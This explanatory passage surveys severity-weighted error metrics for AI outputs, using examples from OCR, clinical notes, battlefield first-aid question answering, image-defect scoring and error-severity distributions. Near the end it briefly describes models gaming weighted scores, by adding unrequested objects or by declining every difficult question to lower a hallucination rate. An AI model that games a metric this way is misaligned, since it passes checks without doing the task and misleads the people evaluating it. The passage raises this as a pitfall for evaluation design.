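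Readers rated about 85 single errors in each of English, Vietnamese and Chinese to check the severities. When Nguyen and Zang sorted the errors by these severities, the top 10% contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the 10% that readers rated worst. When they sorted by each edit's share of the ordinary CER, the top 10% contained only 29% to 55% as much.

The weighted total was no better than a simpler count for grading whole transcriptions. CER computed after removing spaces, punctuation and differences in capitalization matched readers' ratings at least as well in all three languages (in English, its rank correlation was 0.93, against 0.89 for semCER). Nguyen and Zang therefore recommend the simpler score for grading a whole text and the severities for deciding which errors to fix first.

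The simpler score can miss small high-stakes details because it removes punctuation and symbols. "2.5 mg" and "25 mg" become identical, and "−18 °C" loses its minus sign. The weighted version keeps these details, but no severity exceeds 1. In a leaflet of 600 characters, losing the decimal point therefore adds at most 1/600 to the error rate, which is what it adds without weights. The weights make harmless errors count less, but they cannot make a dangerous one stand out in a long text.

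### Omissions in medical notes

Medical researchers grade errors by what could happen to the patient. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model write notes from transcripts of 25 doctor's appointments, using 18 different set-ups. Fifty doctors checked the 450 notes, with two reviewing each sentence and a senior clinician settling disagreements. They marked an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

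The model left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%), and 286 of these omissions (17%) were major. It invented the content of 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.5%), and 84 of these inventions (44%) were major. An invention was more likely to be major than an omission, but omissions were so much more common that the average note had 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major inventions. Comparing only the share of major errors within each type would therefore wrongly give priority to inventions.

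*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale. Physicians reviewed 356 notes that an AI tool had drafted while listening to their own appointments. They rated the potential harm s from 0 to 5 for each of four error types: wrongly included material, omissions, inventions and bias. A note's score is the sum of 1 − 0.2·s over the four types, so a perfect note gets 4.

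The median score was 4.0. Yet 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that a physician rated 4 or 5 for severity, such as leaving out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Omissions were the most common type of error, found in 64 notes, and 7 of those were this severe.

The formula also makes small errors add up too easily. A wrong medication dose in the treatment plan, one of the examples rated 4, lowers an otherwise perfect note's score to 3.2. Four trivial slips, one of each type and each rated 1, would also lower a perfect note's score to 3.2.

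### A risk-weighted rate for battlefield first aid

A weighted measure can also include the choice not to answer. Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026), in *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, tested five models that answer questions about pictures. The pictures show battlefield first aid, and some of the questions have no answer in the picture, so the correct response is to decline. Their risk-weighted hallucination rate is

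RWHR = Σ a_i · w_i · h_i / Σ a_i

where a_i is 1 if the model answers question i instead of declining, and h_i is 1 if that answer is wrong. The weight w_i is 3 for treatments of bleeding, airway and breathing, 2 for treatments such as intravenous access, and 1 for paperwork. The result is an average weighted error per answered question, so it can exceed 1.

Qwen2-VL-7B recognized the treatment most often, in 85% of cases, but it declined only 26% of the unanswerable questions and had the worst RWHR, at 0.92. InternVL3-38B recognized the treatment in 74% of cases, declined 93% of the unanswerable questions, and had the best RWHR, at 0.42.

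The weights contributed little to this reversal. Of the 431 answerable items, 378 have the top weight of 3, so the formula multiplies nearly every error by the same number. The ranking changed because Kim and colleagues also counted confident answers to unanswerable questions. Weights cannot separate serious errors from the rest if almost every item is rated critical.

### Importance scores for flaws in pictures

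*Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Structured Defect Grounding, a method that records each flaw in a generated image as a box on the picture, a type, a short description and an importance score from 1 to 100. The type is either artifact or misalignment. An artifact is a visual flaw such as fused fingers or garbled letters, and a misalignment is a mismatch with the prompt, such as a missing object or a wrong count.

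One dataset contains 30,096 pictures, each 1024 pixels square, from four recent open generators, including FLUX.2 dev. A team of 112 annotators spent about 1,085 hours drawing boxes around the flaws and describing them. About 25% of the pictures had no flaws, 36% had only artifacts, 16% only misalignments, and 23% both.

People often disagreed about where the flaws were. Sixteen other annotators marked the test pictures again, and two boxes counted as a match if their overlap was at least half of the area they covered together. Agreement was 0.28 for artifacts and 0.41 for misalignments, where 1 means that every box matched. A small vision-language model trained on the data scored nearly as high, at 0.26 and 0.39.

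Gemini 3 Pro, not the annotators, assigned the importance scores. To check them, two people each rated the severity of 250 flaws without seeing Gemini's scores. On a five-class scale, their ratings matched Gemini's 65% of the time and were within one class 97% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.786. The two people rated different flaws, so the check did not measure whether they agreed with each other.

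Gemini's instructions are to consider first how easily a typical viewer would spot a flaw, then whether it changes the picture's meaning, then its area and whether it affects the main subject. Importance here therefore means damage to the quality of the image, which can be nearly the opposite of stakes. A missing stop sign at the edge of a street is small, hard to notice and far from the main subject, so it would probably score low. Nguyen and Zang's scale gives its highest severity to errors that nobody notices, so a lost decimal point in a dose could rank near the top of their scale and near the bottom of Gemini's.

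Zhang and colleagues also use the scores to train generators. They start from Flow-GRPO, the method described in the last section, which gives each finished picture a single reward. They then lower the reward in the cells that a flaw covers. For a cell x, the reward is

R_x = R − σ · (0.5 · A_x + 0.05 · M_x)

where R is the reward for the whole picture and σ is its standard deviation over eight pictures made from the same prompt. A_x is the importance, divided by 100, of the most important artifact covering the cell, and M_x is the same for misalignments. The program then compares the eight pictures cell by cell, so a picture can receive encouragement in one place and discouragement in another.

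The weight on misalignments is ten times smaller because their boxes are about ten times larger on average, which roughly balances the total penalty. But a small missing object gets the small weight without the large box, so its total penalty is small. If the box for a missing sign has an importance of 30, the penalty in its cells is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a smudge of the same size and importance.

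After 500 training steps on FLUX.1-dev, five automatic scores had improved by an average of 2.4%, whereas a fake-image detector scored pictures from ordinary Flow-GRPO with the same base reward as clearly less real. On Qwen-Image, the average gain was 1.1%. None of the five scores measures how many objects are missing.

In a separate test, the image editor GPT-Image-1.5 corrected pictures using the detected flaws as guidance. Two annotators compared the results with those of an editor given only the caption. They judged the guided edit better in 10% of comparisons and worse in 3%, and saw no difference in 87%.

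### When weights change the result

The effect of weights follows from a short calculation. If c̄ is the ordinary score and w̄ is the average weight, then

S = c̄ + Cov(w, c) / w̄

where Cov(w, c) is the covariance between weight and correctness. It is positive if a system does better on the elements that matter more, and negative if it does worse. Generator A's only failure is on the heaviest element, so this term lowers its score from 95% to 66%. Generator B fails only on light elements, so its score rises from 80% to 86%. Two systems that fail on the same kinds of elements will move up or down together, and their ranking will usually survive.

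Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, found this pattern in medical question answering. They tested methods that estimate how confident a model should be in its answer, so that a hospital could accept the most confident answers without review. Coverage is the share of answers a hospital could accept while keeping errors among them at or below 20%. In a side analysis, they sorted question types into three classes of potential harm and weighted both errors and coverage. The table shows a leading method on each of two datasets.

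| Dataset | Coverage, weights 1/1/1 | Coverage, weights 1/2/4 | Coverage, weights 1/3/9 | Accuracy on low / moderate / high harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% | 79% / 59% / 43% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 12.4% | 38% / 45% / 50% |

The ranking of the methods barely changed on either dataset. On SLAKE, though, the steepest weights roughly halved every method's coverage because the models did worst on the high-harm questions. On GMAI-MMBench, the models did best on those questions, and coverage rose slightly.

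These coverages are upper limits because Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same answers they scored. A language model drafted the harm classes, and no clinician validated them. The result still shows why a developer should check accuracy separately for each level of stakes before building a weighted score. On SLAKE, a hospital could ignore the weights when choosing between two methods but would need them to decide how much human review to keep.

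Results for image generators may look more like those for SLAKE, because small elements are easy to lose and sometimes critical. If so, weighting errors by consequence would lower every generator's score but change the ranking only where one generator preserves critical elements better than another.

### Rare and severe errors

Averages become unreliable when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose a generator makes a slight error of weight 1 in one picture in ten and a disastrous error of weight 1,000 in one picture in a thousand. The slight errors add 0.1 to the average weighted error per picture, and the disastrous ones add 1.0. A test of 300 pictures has a 74% chance of containing no disastrous error, since 0.999^300 ≈ 0.74. Most tests of this size would therefore give an average near 0.1, although the true value is 1.1.

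Language models seem to differ in how often their errors are severe, even when they make equally many. For Wang (2026), *ERRORQUAKE*, 21 open models answered 10,000 questions, and AI judges rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps. Wang then fitted a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b · m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. Each extra point of severity divides that number by 10^b, so a smaller b means a larger share of errors are severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. If each model made 100 errors of severity 2 or more, the fitted lines would imply about 22 errors of severity 3 or more for DeepSeek and about 8 for Ministral.

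With the AI judges' ratings, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of b. Wang's main result is 85 pairs based on human ratings, which is hard to reconcile with people having rated only 15 models, because those form only 105 pairs. Several checks that Wang specified in advance also failed. Merging the nine severity steps into five or seven substantially changed the ranking of the models. Minor errors on easy questions did not predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, and 17 of the 21 models made more than predicted.

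Wang calls the distributions heavy-tailed, but on a scale that stops at 4 this only means that the number of errors falls more slowly than an exponential curve as severity rises. The cap also limits the worst fabrication to eight times the weight of the slightest imprecision, which is far too little if the fabrication sends someone to prison.

Despite these weaknesses, the comparison supports the simple practice of publishing how many errors fall into each severity class. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors in AI-written summaries of 100 emergency department visits had a low potential for harm on average. The average would still be low if two or three of the errors were dangerous.

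### Who sets the weights

Severity weights make someone's opinion about consequences part of a measurement, so it matters who sets them. Language models supplied the severities for misread text, the importance scores for picture flaws and the first draft of the harm classes in the work by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. Kim and colleagues set their own weights. Taylor and colleagues relied on the treating physicians, who knew the patients but were rating notes on their own appointments. Even in medicine, few researchers weight errors by their consequences. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, a review of 30 studies on medical summarization found only one that analyzed how the model's errors could harm patients.

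Experts can disagree strongly about how severe an error is. When two physicians rated the errors in the battlefield data, their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average ratings still rose with the formula's weights, at 1.0, 2.05 and 2.4 for treatments weighted 1, 2 and 3, but the second and third classes were much closer together in the ratings than in the formula.

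Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable. In Wang's study, reliability was 0.66 for one person's ratings and 0.85 for the average of three. Using fewer classes may also make raters more consistent, but it can change the results, as Wang's failed check on merging classes shows.

The right weight also depends on how people use the picture. The stop sign should have a weight of 10 or far more in a driving test and perhaps 0 on a novel's cover. No single set of weights can suit a general image benchmark, but if the benchmark publishes which elements each generator got wrong, users can apply their own weights. It could also report break-even weights, like the 4 in the street scene, so that readers can judge a ranking without accepting any particular weight. Kim and colleagues say that their weighted rate should not replace unweighted results.

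A developer can also pick the winner by choosing the weights after seeing the results, since any weight below 4 favors generator A. Setting the weights before the test prevents this. A long list of trivial elements reduces the effect of a high weight. With 99 trivial elements instead of 19, a picture missing only the stop sign scores 99/109 = 91% even with the weight of 10.

A model trained on a weighted score can learn to exploit it. A generator rewarded heavily for stop signs may draw them where nobody asked for them, or make them too large, as happened with heavily weighted tumors in medical images. A separate penalty for additions, similar to the contradiction score of Yu and colleagues, would discourage this. A model can improve its RWHR by declining every difficult question, so Kim and colleagues want the share of answered questions reported alongside it.

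### Pass-or-fail checks and separate counts

The simplest alternative is to name a few critical elements and fail any picture that gets one wrong. Generator A then fails the street scene no matter how many trivial elements we add to the list, and generator B passes with an ordinary score of 80%. Weighting approaches this rule as the weight of the sign grows without limit, because A's score approaches 0 and B's approaches 100%.

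The strict score in GenExam treats every element as critical, so a missing flowerpot fails a picture just as a missing stop sign does. A test with a short list of critical elements avoids this, but someone has to write the list, and sorting elements into critical and trivial is itself a crude weighting. An automatic judge that wrongly rejects 5% of correct elements would also fail about 14% of flawless pictures with three critical elements (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14), so people should confirm the failures.

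Pass-or-fail checks also give no credit for partial progress, so they are a poor reward for training a generator that almost always fails. They suit decisions about whether to use a picture or release a system.

The other option is to publish a separate count for each severity class and type of error, with no total. Asgari and colleagues did this when they compared prompts for their note-writing model. Each row of the table covers the same 25 appointments.

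| Set-up | Major inventions | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with new style instructions | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extracting facts from the transcript first | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The prompt with new style instructions is best in every column and the extraction step is worst, so any positive weights give the same ranking. Weights are needed only when one system is better in one column and worse in another, as when Asgari and colleagues compared the new style instructions with their original prompt. Omissions fell but inventions, most of them minor, rose slightly, so choosing between the prompts meant deciding how many minor inventions one major omission is worth.

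For image generators, the columns could be omitted, malformed, replaced and duplicated elements, each split into critical and minor. The counts in the critical columns would often be very small, so the size of the test matters. If a generator draws 300 requested stop signs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass the test 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with the same 95% confidence takes about 3,000 signs without a failure.
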